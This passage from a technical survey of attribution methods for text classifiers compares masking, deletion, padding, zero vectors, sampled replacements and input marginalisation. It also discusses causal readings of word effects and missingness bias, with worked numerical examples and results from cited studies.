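The first term is the mean output when xᵢ is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is either this mean averaged over all values xᵢ could take, or the mean at a chosen reference value.

If "not" occurs in 10% of all reviews, the invented classifier for "not good" has a mean output of 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.825 with "good" set to present, and 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.49 with "good" set to absent. If absence is the baseline, the effect of "good" is 0.335, the same as its corpus average in the earlier example. If the baseline is the average of the two means, the presence of "good" scores about +0.17 and its absence about −0.17.

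Both lines of this calculation use the same 10% for "not", which is valid only if setting "good" leaves the distribution of the other words unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that it does in a feedforward network, where signals run only from input to output, provided that no input causes another. The inputs may still share a common cause.

The method measures the direct effect of each word, with later words fixed. Words can cause one another when a text is written, since a writer who has put down "San" will probably continue with "Francisco". But the classifier receives a finished text, and replacing "San" in it doesn't change "Francisco". The method therefore leaves out indirect effects, which Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) study in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*. For example, a person's socioeconomic status affects their education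 and job, and through them their income. A standard network that predicts income from all three has no links among its inputs, so it misses any indirect effect of status. Reddy and colleagues add such links and train them with the rest of the network. Their method needs at least a partial causal graph of the inputs, which nobody has for the words of a review.

The assumption can be harder to justify for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a summary forward. An ordinary recurrent classifier causes no difficulty because its outputs don't return as inputs, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues' method can unroll it and treat it like a feedforward network. When outputs do return as inputs, setting one input changes the inputs at later steps. This applies to their network for flight data, which predicts an aircraft's next readings from its own previous predictions. For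 that network, they had to set the value, run the network over every training sequence again and measure the new distribution.

When a language model writes out its reasoning before giving a label, masking a word in the prompt may change that reasoning, which then influences the label. A researcher can hold the reasoning fixed to measure the direct effect, or let the model write it again to measure the total effect.

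Chattopadhyay and colleagues also consider a feature's score biased if it depends on the other features. For the function a × b with a reference point of (2, 2), the integrated gradients score for a is 3.5 at (3, 5) and 51 at (3, 100). But lowering a from 3 to 2 reduces the output by 5 at the first point and by 100 at the second. A score for a single text should reflect this difference, since a word's effect can depend on the other words, as the effect of "good" depended on "not".

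### Altered texts and ordinary behaviour

Suppose a classifier lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.05 whenever it receives a mask token, whichever word the token replaces. Masking "the" would then have an effect of 0.05, which is the correct effect of the intervention. But the classifier never receives a mask token in ordinary use, so we learn little from the result about how it uses "the".

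Agreement between several reference states would make such an artefact less likely. Another remedy is to rewrite the text fluently, as Ravuru and Srivastava did, so that it resembles the texts the model was trained on. But a fluent rewrite can change more than one thing. By default, their program removes all the confirmed patterns in a text together, so part of the shift attributed to one pattern may be due to another. For online comments, they ran a stricter version that removes one pattern and preserves the rest. Masking a single word isolates one change better but produces less natural text.

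The problem is more serious for some models and masking methods than for others, so this assumption needs evidence in each case, unlike the claim that nothing confounds the comparison.

### The change in loss as a causal score

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, use a different notion of cause, which comes from the economist Clive Granger. In Granger's sense, a variable causes an outcome if leaving it out makes the outcome harder to predict. Schwab and Karlen therefore score feature i by the change in the model's loss:

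Δεᵢ = loss without feature i − loss with all features

They divide each score by the sum of the scores and train a second model to predict the resulting shares. Once trained, the second model can explain a new input without its label or any further removals.

Granger's definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that the cause comes before the effect. Both assumptions are usually impossible to verify, but Schwab and Karlen argue that a predictive model meets them, since its inputs always precede its output and, on deterministic hardware and software, nothing else influences that output.

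This is a good defence of the claim that a feature affects the output, but the score also depends on the true label. If the true label of "not good" is negative, the usual loss for classifiers (minus the natural log of the probability given to the true label) yields scores of +0.35 for "good" and +2.14 for "not". If the review was sarcastic and its true label is positive, the scores are −0.98 for "good" and −1.79 for "not", even though the classifier behaves identically in both cases.

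Dividing each word's change in loss by the sum of the changes makes it harder to notice whether the word increased or reduced the error. The shares of "good" and "not" are 0.14 and 0.86 with the negative label, and 0.35 and 0.65 with the positive one. With the positive label, both words increased the error, but their shares are positive because a negative change is divided by a negative sum. The change in output shows what moved the prediction more directly than the change in loss does.

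### Model effect and world effect

Suppose a director's films are consistently good, and 95% of the reviews mentioning her are positive. Reviewers express their praise through other words, and her name only accompanies it. A classifier trained on these reviews gives a new, lukewarm review a 0.80 probability of being positive, and masking her name lowers this to 0.55. The name has a model effect of +0.25, and all five assumptions may hold. Its world effect is zero, because adding it to a review would not improve the film or make the review seem more favourable to a reader who has never heard of her.

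An auditor who suspects that the classifier rates this director's failures too favorably needs the model effect, while a publicist deciding whether to put her name in an advertisement needs the world effect on readers.

An item that helps determine the true label can also have no effect on a model's predictions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on artificial sequences whose labels depended on the first three items. The network was 98.94% accurate, yet their method gave the third item a score of zero. To check this, they replaced each of the three items with random values in a million sequences. The predictions changed 1,956 times for the first item, nine times for the second and never for the third.

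Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, worked out when the two kinds of effect go together. A feature's average effect on the model is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome if

- the statistical dependencies in the data match the real causal structure,
- the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly,
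- the inputs include every relevant variable, and
- no input is a consequence of the outcome.

Under these conditions, the director's name would have no effect on the model, because the name adds nothing once the other words are fixed. A non-zero effect means at least one condition fails. The model may have learned the probabilities imperfectly, or the name may be a proxy for something missing from the input.

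Cheng and colleagues tested this on data simulated from random causal graphs. When the inputs included every variable, the features with non-zero effects matched the true direct causes almost perfectly. When the simulation hid some causes but left inputs closely linked to them, agreement ranged from 84% to 99%, counting those linked inputs as correct. When it hid six causes and left no such inputs, agreement fell to around 70% and the models' accuracy to between 63% and 68%.

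High accuracy does not guarantee a valid causal reading either. On simulated car insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. The six largest effects in the regression all belonged to direct causes of the cost (car damage and theft), but in the random forest, two features for accident severity, only an indirect cause, ranked fourth and fifth.

Whether the words of a text can cause its label depends on where the label comes from. If annotators read a review and label it, the words are among the causes of the label. The IMDB labels, however, come from the reviewers' own star ratings. A reviewer's opinion causes both the rating and the words, so deleting "masterpiece" from the review would not change the rating. By the criteria of Cheng and colleagues, the words are at best stand-ins for the opinion.

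### Estimating the world effect of "love"

IMDB reviews that contain "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to be positive. Frees and Pollack tried to estimate how much of this gap the word itself causes. Their network, CausalSent, passes each review through a small relative of BERT and sends the result to two output heads. One head, g, predicts the sentiment. The other, α, produces a weight for correcting the estimate:

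effect = (1/n) Σ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)] + (1/n) Σ α(Zᵢ)(Yᵢ − g(Zᵢ))

Zᵢ is the whole review, Xᵢ is its words other than "love", and Yᵢ is its label. 1 means "love" is present and 0 means it is absent. The first sum is the average model effect. The second corrects that average using the model's errors on real labels.

The ideal weight for a review with the word is one divided by the chance that a review with the same other words would contain it. If that chance were 50% for every review, the ideal weight would be +2 for reviews with the word and −2 for the rest. Suppose the model effect is 0.10, and the model's predictions are on average 0.05 too high for reviews with the word and correct for the others. With these weights, the correction is −0.05, which leaves a world effect of 0.05. If the chance is instead 1%, the weight is 100, and a few reviews can dominate the result. Estimating such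 small chances and dividing by them is unstable, so Frees and Pollack train the second head to produce the weights directly.

Frees and Pollack validated the network by adding a word such as "asparagus" to the start of half the reviews and flipping labels until the word had a known effect. For true effects of −0.5, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the mean estimates were −0.47, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.47. The average error was between 9.7% and 22.4% of the true effect. An earlier model by Bansal and Sharma had errors of 31.2% to 59.1%, but on a different dataset of online comments. Frees and Pollack's network, applied to comments from the same source without retuning, overestimated effects by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.

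Frees and Pollack estimated a world effect of +2.9 percentage points for "love", with a range of 2.3 to 3.4 across settings. The direction of the correction is plausible, since many of the sampled uses of "love" were unrelated to the reviewer's opinion of the film. The figure itself deserves less trust. Reviewers do not use "love" at random, but the validation placed "asparagus" in reviews at random, so there was no confounding to remove, and a simple comparison of reviews with and without the word would have given the right answer. Frees and Pollack also acknowledge that their data violate a central assumption called overlap, which requires comparable texts both with and without the word.

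### The confounder trap

Neubrander and colleagues explain why overlap fails so easily in studies of how wording affects readers. Suppose researchers want to know whether positive wording in product reviews increases sales. Books may sell better than films and also attract more positive reviews, so a fair comparison has to adjust for product type. Researchers commonly do this by computing an embedding of each whole review and comparing reviews with similar embeddings. But the embedding also encodes the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" or "hated". Positive and negative reviews therefore end up in separate regions of the embedding space, and no positive review has a negative counterpart to compare it with.

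The more accurately the embedding predicts the treatment, the fewer reviews can be in the usable range, where the chance of treatment given the embedding is between 0.1 and 0.9. Even the best guess is wrong at least 10% of the time for these reviews, so if R is the lowest possible error rate for guessing the treatment from the embedding, their share of the total is at most R/0.1. If a classifier can guess the treatment with 1% error, at most 10% of the reviews are in this range.

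The fix is to mask the words that define the treatment before computing the embedding. "I loved this book" and "I hated this book" then become identical, and the adjustment can still use "book". Masking here keeps the treatment out of the variables used for adjustment, which is a different purpose from its use in measuring a model effect. The outcome still comes from readers.

Neubrander and colleagues prove that removing the treatment words preserves overlap if the remaining text contains no clue to the treatment other than the confounders. Replacing the words with mask tokens does not guarantee overlap, because the number of masks can itself be a clue. For language models, they therefore train on masked text but compute the final estimates from the original text.

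In simulations with a true effect of 0.5, an unadjusted comparison was off by 0.11 on average. Adjusting for the full text by weighting only reduced the bias to 0.09, and 99.98% of documents were outside the usable range. Masking reduced the bias to under 0.01 and the share outside the range to 1.7%. In another set of simulations, based on real Amazon reviews, masking had the lowest mean squared error in three of four settings.

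They also applied the method to 8,000 complaints about financial companies to test whether hedged wording affects the chance of a timely response. The raw difference in the rate of timely responses was −3.3 percentage points. With masking, the estimate was −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.3), so the data give no clear sign of an effect.

Masking only works if researchers can list the words that define the treatment, which is easier for positive sentiment than for politeness. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, study features that have no such list. They push a language model's internal activations towards a chosen feature to generate variants of a text, which researchers could then assign to readers at random. This makes the groups of readers comparable, but the variants may also differ in length, tone or topic.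 Feldman and colleagues therefore adjust for embeddings of the texts, after subtracting the part of the embeddings that the strength of the chosen feature predicts.

In their simulations, this gave better estimates than adjusting for the full embeddings. It could still remove too much, since it would also partly remove any confounder correlated with the feature. Neubrander and colleagues found an extreme case of this with a different method, which erases from a representation everything that linearly predicts the treatment. It restored overlap almost completely, but the estimates were as biased as the unadjusted comparison.

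## What stands in for a masked word

Researchers have used at least eight reference states for a masked word. These act on different parts of the network, and they can give different effects for the same word because each compares the word with a different alternative.

### Eight reference states

Deletion shifts the later words and may change neighbouring tokens, so the measured effect includes both side effects.

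The mask token avoids the shift, but its learned embedding is not neutral. BERT learned to predict the word that this token replaced, so its layers may partly reconstruct a missing word from the context. BERT did not learn to do this for the "unknown word" token, which it rarely received in training because its tokenizer splits most unfamiliar words into known pieces. BERT's response to that token may therefore be arbitrary.

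Programs make all the texts in a batch the same length by adding padding tokens to the shorter ones, and they block attention to those tokens. If a researcher replaces a word with a padding token but leaves attention to it on, the network receives an embedding that it normally doesn't use.

When the embedding is a zero vector, BERT still adds the position vector, and layer normalisation then makes that vector much larger. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation (it also applies learned constants, left out here). Suppose a token's embedding is (3, −1, −1, −1) and its position vector is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Normalisation divides their sum by 1.79, so the position vector changes each coordinate by only about 0.06. If the embedding is zero, normalisation divides by 0.1 and the result is (1, −1, 1, −1), which makes the position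 vector's contribution about 18 times as large.

LLaMA models add no position vector to the embedding, so a zero vector stays zero after the first normalisation. Attention in the first layer then fills the masked position with an unweighted average of information from the words before it.

Two further reference states act on attention directly. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with every position's key, which gives each position a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network sums the values using those weights.

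Blocking attention to a word removes its score before the softmax, so the other weights grow to add up to 1. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, blocked tokens this way to test explanations of a question-answering model, which avoided the side effects of deletion.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* that zeroing a word's key and value vectors is a different operation. A key of zero gives a score of zero, which the softmax still turns into a positive weight. The word therefore takes up a share of the attention, but its zero value vector adds nothing to the sum. The table shows the weights for invented scores of 1 for "Predator", 2 for "masterpiece" and 0 for "a".

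| Change to "masterpiece" | Weight on "Predator" | Weight on "masterpiece" | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Attention blocked | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Key and value set to zero | 0.58 | 0.21 (of a zero value) | 0.21 |

The effect of zeroing a word's vectors also depends on when this happens. Jiang and colleagues zero them after the model has processed the whole prompt, so later words can still carry information from the removed word. They use this method to alter a model's reasoning, but they measure a word's influence by deleting it.

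Finally, a researcher can fill the gap with another word from a language model's predictions. The classifier then processes a fluent sentence, which may have a different meaning from the original.

### One sentence, eight questions

For "Predator is a masterpiece", each reference state completes the question "How would the output change if ..." differently.

| Reference state for "masterpiece" | How would the output change if ... |
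|---|---|
| Deletion | the review stopped after "Predator is a"? |
| Mask token | the review had a hidden word at the end? |
| Unknown token | the last word were outside the vocabulary? |
| Padding token | filler took the place of the last word? |
| Zero vector | the input showed that there was a fourth token, but not which one? |
| Blocked attention | no other position could draw on the last word? |
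| Zeroed key and value | attention to the last word brought back nothing? |
| Sampled word | the reviewer had written another likely word? |

The effect of a word depends on which word replaces it. Suppose the classifier's probability of "positive" is 0.88 when the last word of a text is "masterpiece", 0.60 when it is "film", 0.90 when it is "classic" and 0.05 when it is "failure". The effect of "masterpiece" is then +0.28 compared with "film", −0.02 compared with "classic" and +0.83 compared with "failure". If a language model proposes these three replacements with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the classifier's average output for them is 0.58, and the average effect of "masterpiece" is +0.30.

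This average happens to be close to the earlier effects of deletion (0.31) and of a zero vector (0.33), but a classifier that is sensitive to grammar could behave very differently. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine one that labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would then have a large effect, whether or not the word expresses an opinion. In a negative review, deleting a word would have no effect.

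### Input marginalisation

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, average over the words that could fill the gap, weighting each by its probability in context:

p(y | text without word i) = Σ p(w | text without word i) × p(y | text with w in place of word i)

The sum runs over all words w in the vocabulary. BERT supplies the first factor, since it can predict the word behind a mask token, and the classifier under study supplies the second. The score of word i is a difference in log-odds, here with logarithms to base 2:

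score = log₂ odds(y | full text) − log₂ odds(y | text without word i)

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem they wanted to solve with the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which the classifier gives a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowers this to 0.890, a fall of about 2.5 in base-2 log-odds from removing one comma. They attribute such results to networks, which tend to make less confident predictions on inputs unlike their training data. Fluent replacements usually change the prediction less. With "a" instead of the comma, the probability is 0.977. With "not" it is 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in this position, so it lowers the weighted average over replacements by just 0.001.

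The full sum requires running the classifier once for each of BERT's 30,522 tokens at each position. Kim and colleagues therefore skip words with a probability below 0.00001. This left an average of 791 words per position, and the scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full sum. A 20-word sentence would still take about 16,000 runs. With a threshold of 0.001, 33 words remained and the correlation was 0.993. The method extends to two words by drawing a replacement for one and then a replacement for the other that fits the first, which multiplies the number of combinations.

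Kim and colleagues tried the method on three sentiment classifiers trained on SST-2, a collection of sentences and phrases from film reviews, and on one classifier for sentence pairs. For comparison, they replaced words with the unknown token or with "zero", their name for the padding token, which is number zero in BERT's vocabulary. (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's erasure sets the embedding itself to zero.) Kim and colleagues left out the mask token, explaining that their classifiers had never received it in training.

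Their main test replaced the highest-scoring words one by one with words sampled from BERT, until 20% of the sentence had changed. If the scores are good, the classifier's probability should fall quickly, which gives a small area under the curve. Across 700 film-review sentences, the area was 0.497 for input marginalisation, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for padding.

Another comparison used the sentiment labels that annotators had given to single words. On average, 72% of the positive words in a sentence were among the ten highest-scoring words under input marginalisation, compared with 64% under padding. Ten words are about half of a typical sentence in this collection, so the test is lenient. The average score of neutral words was 0.053 with input marginalisation and 0.175 with padding. This lower score may not be an improvement, because a method that gave lower scores to all words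 would also pass this test.

Harbecke and Alt had proposed nearly the same method a few months earlier. They subtract probabilities instead of log-odds, and draw 100 replacements per position from BERT instead of summing over the vocabulary. One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Deletion gives "forced" a low score, presumably because the other words are negative enough without it. Their method gives it a high score because the replacements included not only "cold", which left the review negative, but also "warm" and "beautiful", which raised the predicted probability of a positive review to almost 1.

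They also compute the standard deviation of the outputs across the replacements. This number doesn't depend on the original word, so it measures how much a change at that position could matter.

Harbecke and Alt tested whether the reference state matters in practice by computing scores for RoBERTa classifiers on three tasks. The average correlation between the sampled scores and the deletion scores was 0.60 for the sentence pairs of MNLI, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The correlations with scores from the unknown token were slightly lower. Agreement was weakest on grammar, probably because deleting a word can itself change the correct label. The choice of reference state therefore changes the scores, but the correlations do not show which scores are better. Harbecke and Alt point out that there is no general way to evaluate explanation methods.

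### The reply: no advantage over deleting one word

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) reproduced Kim and colleagues' result and added a baseline that the original study lacked, which was to delete each word in turn. They used BERT classifiers on three datasets: film reviews of about 20 tokens, e-SNLI sentence pairs of about 24 tokens, and MultiRC reading-comprehension questions with passages, about 299 tokens in all.

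Two of their six tests remove the highest-scoring words step by step. One deletes the words, and the other replaces them with BERT's top guess, much like the test Kim and colleagues used. In this table, a smaller area means better scores.

| Dataset and test | Input marginalisation | Deleting one word |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, test replaces words | 0.492 | 0.507 |
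| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, test replaces words | 0.282 | 0.333 |

On both datasets, the method that removes words in the same way as the test scores best. Such tests therefore cannot show which reference state is better, and the original evidence for input marginalisation relied mainly on one such test.

Two other tests involve retraining the classifier. Pham and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10%, 20% or 30% of words from all the film-review texts, by deletion or by replacement, and trained five new classifiers each time. If the scores identify the useful words, removing those words should lower accuracy. When the top 10% were deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for the deletion scores and to 76.2% for input marginalisation. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant in this comparison but not in the other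 five. Removing 10% of the words at random left accuracy at 89.2%.

The fifth test compares the scores with words that people had highlighted as important. Deletion agreed better with the highlights on all three datasets, most clearly on the long passages, where its F1 was 0.23 against 0.09. But people may highlight words that a classifier doesn't use, so this is weaker evidence about the classifier.

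The sixth test replaces the classifier's last layer with random numbers, which should change the scores a lot. On film reviews, 71% of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62% of the scores from input marginalisation. The sizes of the scores also changed less with input marginalisation.

### Why predictable words score near zero

Pham and colleagues trace these results to how the average works. Let π be the probability BERT gives to the original word, f the classifier's output on the original text, and r its average output over all other replacements, weighted by their probabilities. The average over all words is then πf + (1 − π)r, so the effect in probability is

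f − [πf + (1 − π)r] = (1 − π)(f − r)

The first factor depends only on BERT, and the second measures how the classifier responds to a change of word. Since f and r lie between 0 and 1, the effect cannot exceed 1 − π.

In the "masterpiece" example, f was 0.88 and r was 0.58, which gave an effect of 0.30 when BERT's proposals did not include "masterpiece" itself. Suppose a longer review makes "masterpiece" so predictable that BERT gives it a probability of 0.9, and nothing else changes. The effect falls to 0.03, even though the classifier responds to every replacement as before.

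Pham and colleagues give an example sentence pair in which the first sentence is about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff and the second is about people preparing cars for racing. The correct label is "contradiction", and people highlight "hot" and "air" as important. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when the word is masked, so its score is close to zero. The score stayed close to zero when the researchers randomised the classifier's last layer three times.

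BERT's top guess matched the original word for 49% of tokens in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in the long passages. BERT gave these correct guesses an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that such a word can score at most about 0.19. This limit holds for differences in probability, but their scores are differences in log-odds, which have no such limit. If f is 0.999, r is 0 and π is 0.81, the score is almost 8. In log-odds, a predictable word is sure to score near zero only if 1 − π is small compared with 1 − f.

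The main point still holds after this correction, because the log-odds score also goes to zero as π approaches 1. In the measured scores, the problem appears mostly in long texts, where the context reveals more about the masked word. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average size of a score on the long passages was 0.02 for input marginalisation and 0.09 for deletion. On sentence pairs, it was 0.15 for both.

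The formula also casts doubt on one of Kim and colleagues' results. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They counted this as an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier had not changed, so the scores fell because of the change in the language model, which had probably become better at predicting "film" and "movie" in a film review.

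An obvious fix is to leave the original word out of the average, which divides the effect in probability by 1 − π and gives f − r. For "hot", this would base the whole score on words such as "compressed" and "open", to which BERT gives almost no probability. Pham and colleagues point out that this brings back the unnatural texts the method was meant to avoid.

### Where fluent replacements did help

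Unnatural text is a smaller problem when only one word is missing. Deleting a single token lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on sentence pairs and 1.1 on the long passages. This left little room for improvement, and replacing the token with fluent predictions from BERT reduced these losses by at most 1.3 points.

LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points. Pham and colleagues therefore tried a version that fills each gap with BERT's top guess. They again removed the highest-scoring words from the film reviews and retrained the classifier. The table gives its accuracy when they deleted those words, and lower accuracy is better.

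| Share of words deleted | Standard LIME | LIME with BERT's guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| 20% | 75.3% | 72.2% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

The new version also did better than the old one when words were replaced instead of deleted, although the two were nearly equal at 30%. It agreed slightly less with human highlights (F1 of 0.557 against 0.568).

Retraining shows how much the removed words reveal about the true label, since the new classifiers can use any words that remain. It doesn't directly show which words the original classifier used. This matters because filling in many words at once can make words that a classifier ignores seem important.

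### Should the replacement depend on the context?

Janzing and colleagues argue that it should not. Let S be the set of features that stay, x_S their values, and X_R the features that a researcher drops. There are two ways to define the model's output without X_R:

conditional: E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S]

unconditional: E[f(x_S, X_R)]

The conditional expectation E[Y | X_S = x_S] draws the dropped features from cases that match the remaining features, S. The interventional expectation E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] draws them from all cases, because setting the features in S by intervention breaks their link with the dropped ones. The dropped features still vary together as they do in the data, since the intervention leaves the links among them intact.

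They wrote this in response to SHAP, a widely used program for Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the values with the conditional average but used the unconditional one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the unconditional average is the right one, and that attempts to get closer to the conditional average made the results worse. They tested this on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion measurements, and the unconditional values came closer to the true contributions. These tests can't settle the dispute on their own, because Janzing and colleagues defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly what the unconditional method computes for a linear model.

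The stronger argument is their earlier example, in which "stunning" and "cinematography" always occur together, in half of all reviews, and the model responds only to "stunning". If a researcher removes only "stunning" and fills the gap according to the context, the replacement is always "stunning" again, because "cinematography" is still in the review. The estimated effect of "stunning" is therefore zero, even though the model uses it. This is the same failure as the near-zero score for "hot". With an unconditional replacement, the estimated effect is 0.5.

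When several words are missing, a word that the classifier ignores can also get credit, as "cinematography" did in the earlier Shapley values. LIME with BERT's guesses can make this error. Input marginalisation of a single word can't, because every replacement for an ignored word gives the same output, so the word's score is zero. It can still miss a word that matters.

Pham and colleagues criticise input marginalisation but still describe it as the closest available estimate of the effect in do-notation. Janzing and colleagues' argument counts against that description. Each replacement is an intervention, since the classifier runs on the altered text, but the weights in the average come from the context. The score therefore combines the classifier's response with the word's predictability, and measures how much the word adds to what the rest of the text already implies. That would be useful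 for finding out what a redacted word would have added, but finding out whether the classifier uses the word requires weights that do not depend on the context.

Kim and colleagues are right that unconditional replacement works badly for language. A word drawn by its overall frequency could turn the review into "Predator is a of". Training data for a film-review classifier contain few sentences like this, so the classifier's response may reveal little about its ordinary behaviour. Kim and colleagues tried drawing words by frequency and with equal probability, and found both misleading. They judged this from a few examples in which the scores did not look sensible, which is not strong evidence, since a classifier may use words that look irrelevant to a person.

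A researcher can avoid both problems for a single word by choosing fluent replacements in advance and reporting the effect relative to each one separately. For example, "masterpiece" adds 0.28 compared with "film" and 0.83 compared with "failure", and neither figure depends on how predictable the word was. The drawback is that the results depend on which replacements the researcher chooses.

### Does the choice change the conclusions?

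Two papers from 2026 repeated an experiment with a second reference state. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) propose gradient-based scores for the words in a language model's prompt. To test the scores, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They then repeated the test using a padding token that the model could still attend to. They tested six small models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families on two tasks, with 1,000 passages each. The tasks were to predict the last word of a story passage and the last word of an English translation from German.

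The main conclusion held with both zero vectors and padding. With zero vectors, one of the new methods significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. With padding, one of the new methods had the best average, or tied for it, in all 12. The detailed results were less stable. The table shows the results for the larger Gemma model on translation, where a more negative number means a larger fall in log-probability and so better scores.

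| How the tokens were scored | Replaced with zero vectors | Replaced with padding |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (older method) | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Input times gradient (older method) | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Fisher Scope (new) | −1.20 | −0.46 |
| Semantic Scope (new) | −1.06 | −0.42 |
| Temperature Scope (new) | −0.99 | −0.48 |
| At random | −0.18 | −0.14 |

Temperature Scope, which scores tokens by their influence on the model's confidence, moved from last place among the five methods to first. For the smaller Gemma model on story passages, the five methods' results ranged from −0.69 to −1.67 with zero vectors, but all were −0.80 or −0.81 with padding. Testing only that model with padding would have made the methods look equally good. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, however, padding generally made the falls larger, so neither reference state is consistently stronger.

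The padding token does not have the same role in every model. Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, because models can give these an unusual amount of attention. But Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so they could not avoid such tokens entirely.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) compared two milder alternatives, deleting words and replacing them with spaces. The researchers trained a model to detect conversations in which a chatbot gives in to a harmful request, and to score the user's words as evidence. Deleting the highest-scoring 15% of the user's words changed the model's decision from "unsafe" to "safe" in 48.4% of 182 unsafe conversations. Replacing every character of those words with a space changed it in 50.0% (95% confidence interval 42.3% to 57.1%).

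Subramanian and colleagues conclude that their result does not depend on whether words are deleted or blanked, and the figures support that. But both methods edit the text before tokenization and remove the words' own tokens, so they are much more alike than a zero vector and a padding token. The two edits may also have changed the decision in different conversations, even though their overall rates are similar.

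## Predictions on masked text the model was never trained on

Replacing "masterpiece" with a mask token removes a word and adds a token that ordinary fine-tuning never paired with a label. Either change can alter the classifier's output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, isolate the effect of the added token with a simple hypothetical case. A researcher fine-tunes BERT on a sentiment dictionary, where every training text is a single word, and then measures each word's effect by masking it. This always leaves the same input, a lone mask token, which never occurred in fine-tuning. The output for that input depends largely on factors such as the random seed, but every word effect is measured as a difference from it.

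In an invented example, two such classifiers start from different random initializations. Both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and they agree on every other word. For a lone mask token, the first outputs 0.50 and the second 0.90. Masking therefore gives "good" an effect of 0.45 in the first classifier and 0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

### Missingness bias

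A systematic shift in predictions that comes from the masking and not from the loss of the masked words is called missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often a classifier predicts each label on masked and on clean inputs:

missingness bias = D_KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(k) ln(p′(k) / p(k))

Here p(k) is the share of clean texts that the classifier gives label k, and p′(k) is the share after masking each word independently with a fixed probability. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of shares are equal and grows as they become more different.

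Suppose a classifier labels 50 of 100 reviews positive and 50 negative, but after random masking it labels 20 positive and 80 negative. The bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19.

The measure is only a warning sign, because it can miss changes in predictions and can rise when the changes are correct. If masking turned 30 of 50 positive predictions negative and 30 of 50 negative predictions positive, the totals would stay the same and the measure would be zero, despite 60 changed labels. It also misses changes in probability that don't change the label. Conversely, if a filter labels 10% of emails as spam and masking hides the words that made them spam, labelling every masked email "not spam" is reasonable, but the measure is 0.11.

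The bias changes word effects in a way that depends on its form. Suppose every mask token lowers the log-odds of "positive" by 0.5, whichever word it replaces. Masking one word at a time then adds 0.5 to the estimated effect of every word, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But "the", with a true effect of 0, now looks positive at +0.5, and a mildly negative word with a true effect of −0.3 gets the wrong sign at +0.2.

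Sridhar and colleagues also warn that people can exploit the difference between masked and ordinary inputs. A developer could train a classifier to use race or gender on ordinary inputs but ignore them on inputs that look masked, and an audit based on masking would not detect this.

### Evidence from fragments and black squares

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) gave an early sign that a model's predictions can be unreliable when words are removed from its input. The paper introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word that seems least important, judged by gradients, as long as the prediction stays the same. On sentence pairs, film reviews and quiz questions, this left almost no words. People who read the reduced texts answered less accurately than people who read the originals, while the models' predictions stayed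 the same because the procedure requires it. Feng and colleagues attributed this to overconfidence and to sensitivity to small changes in the input.

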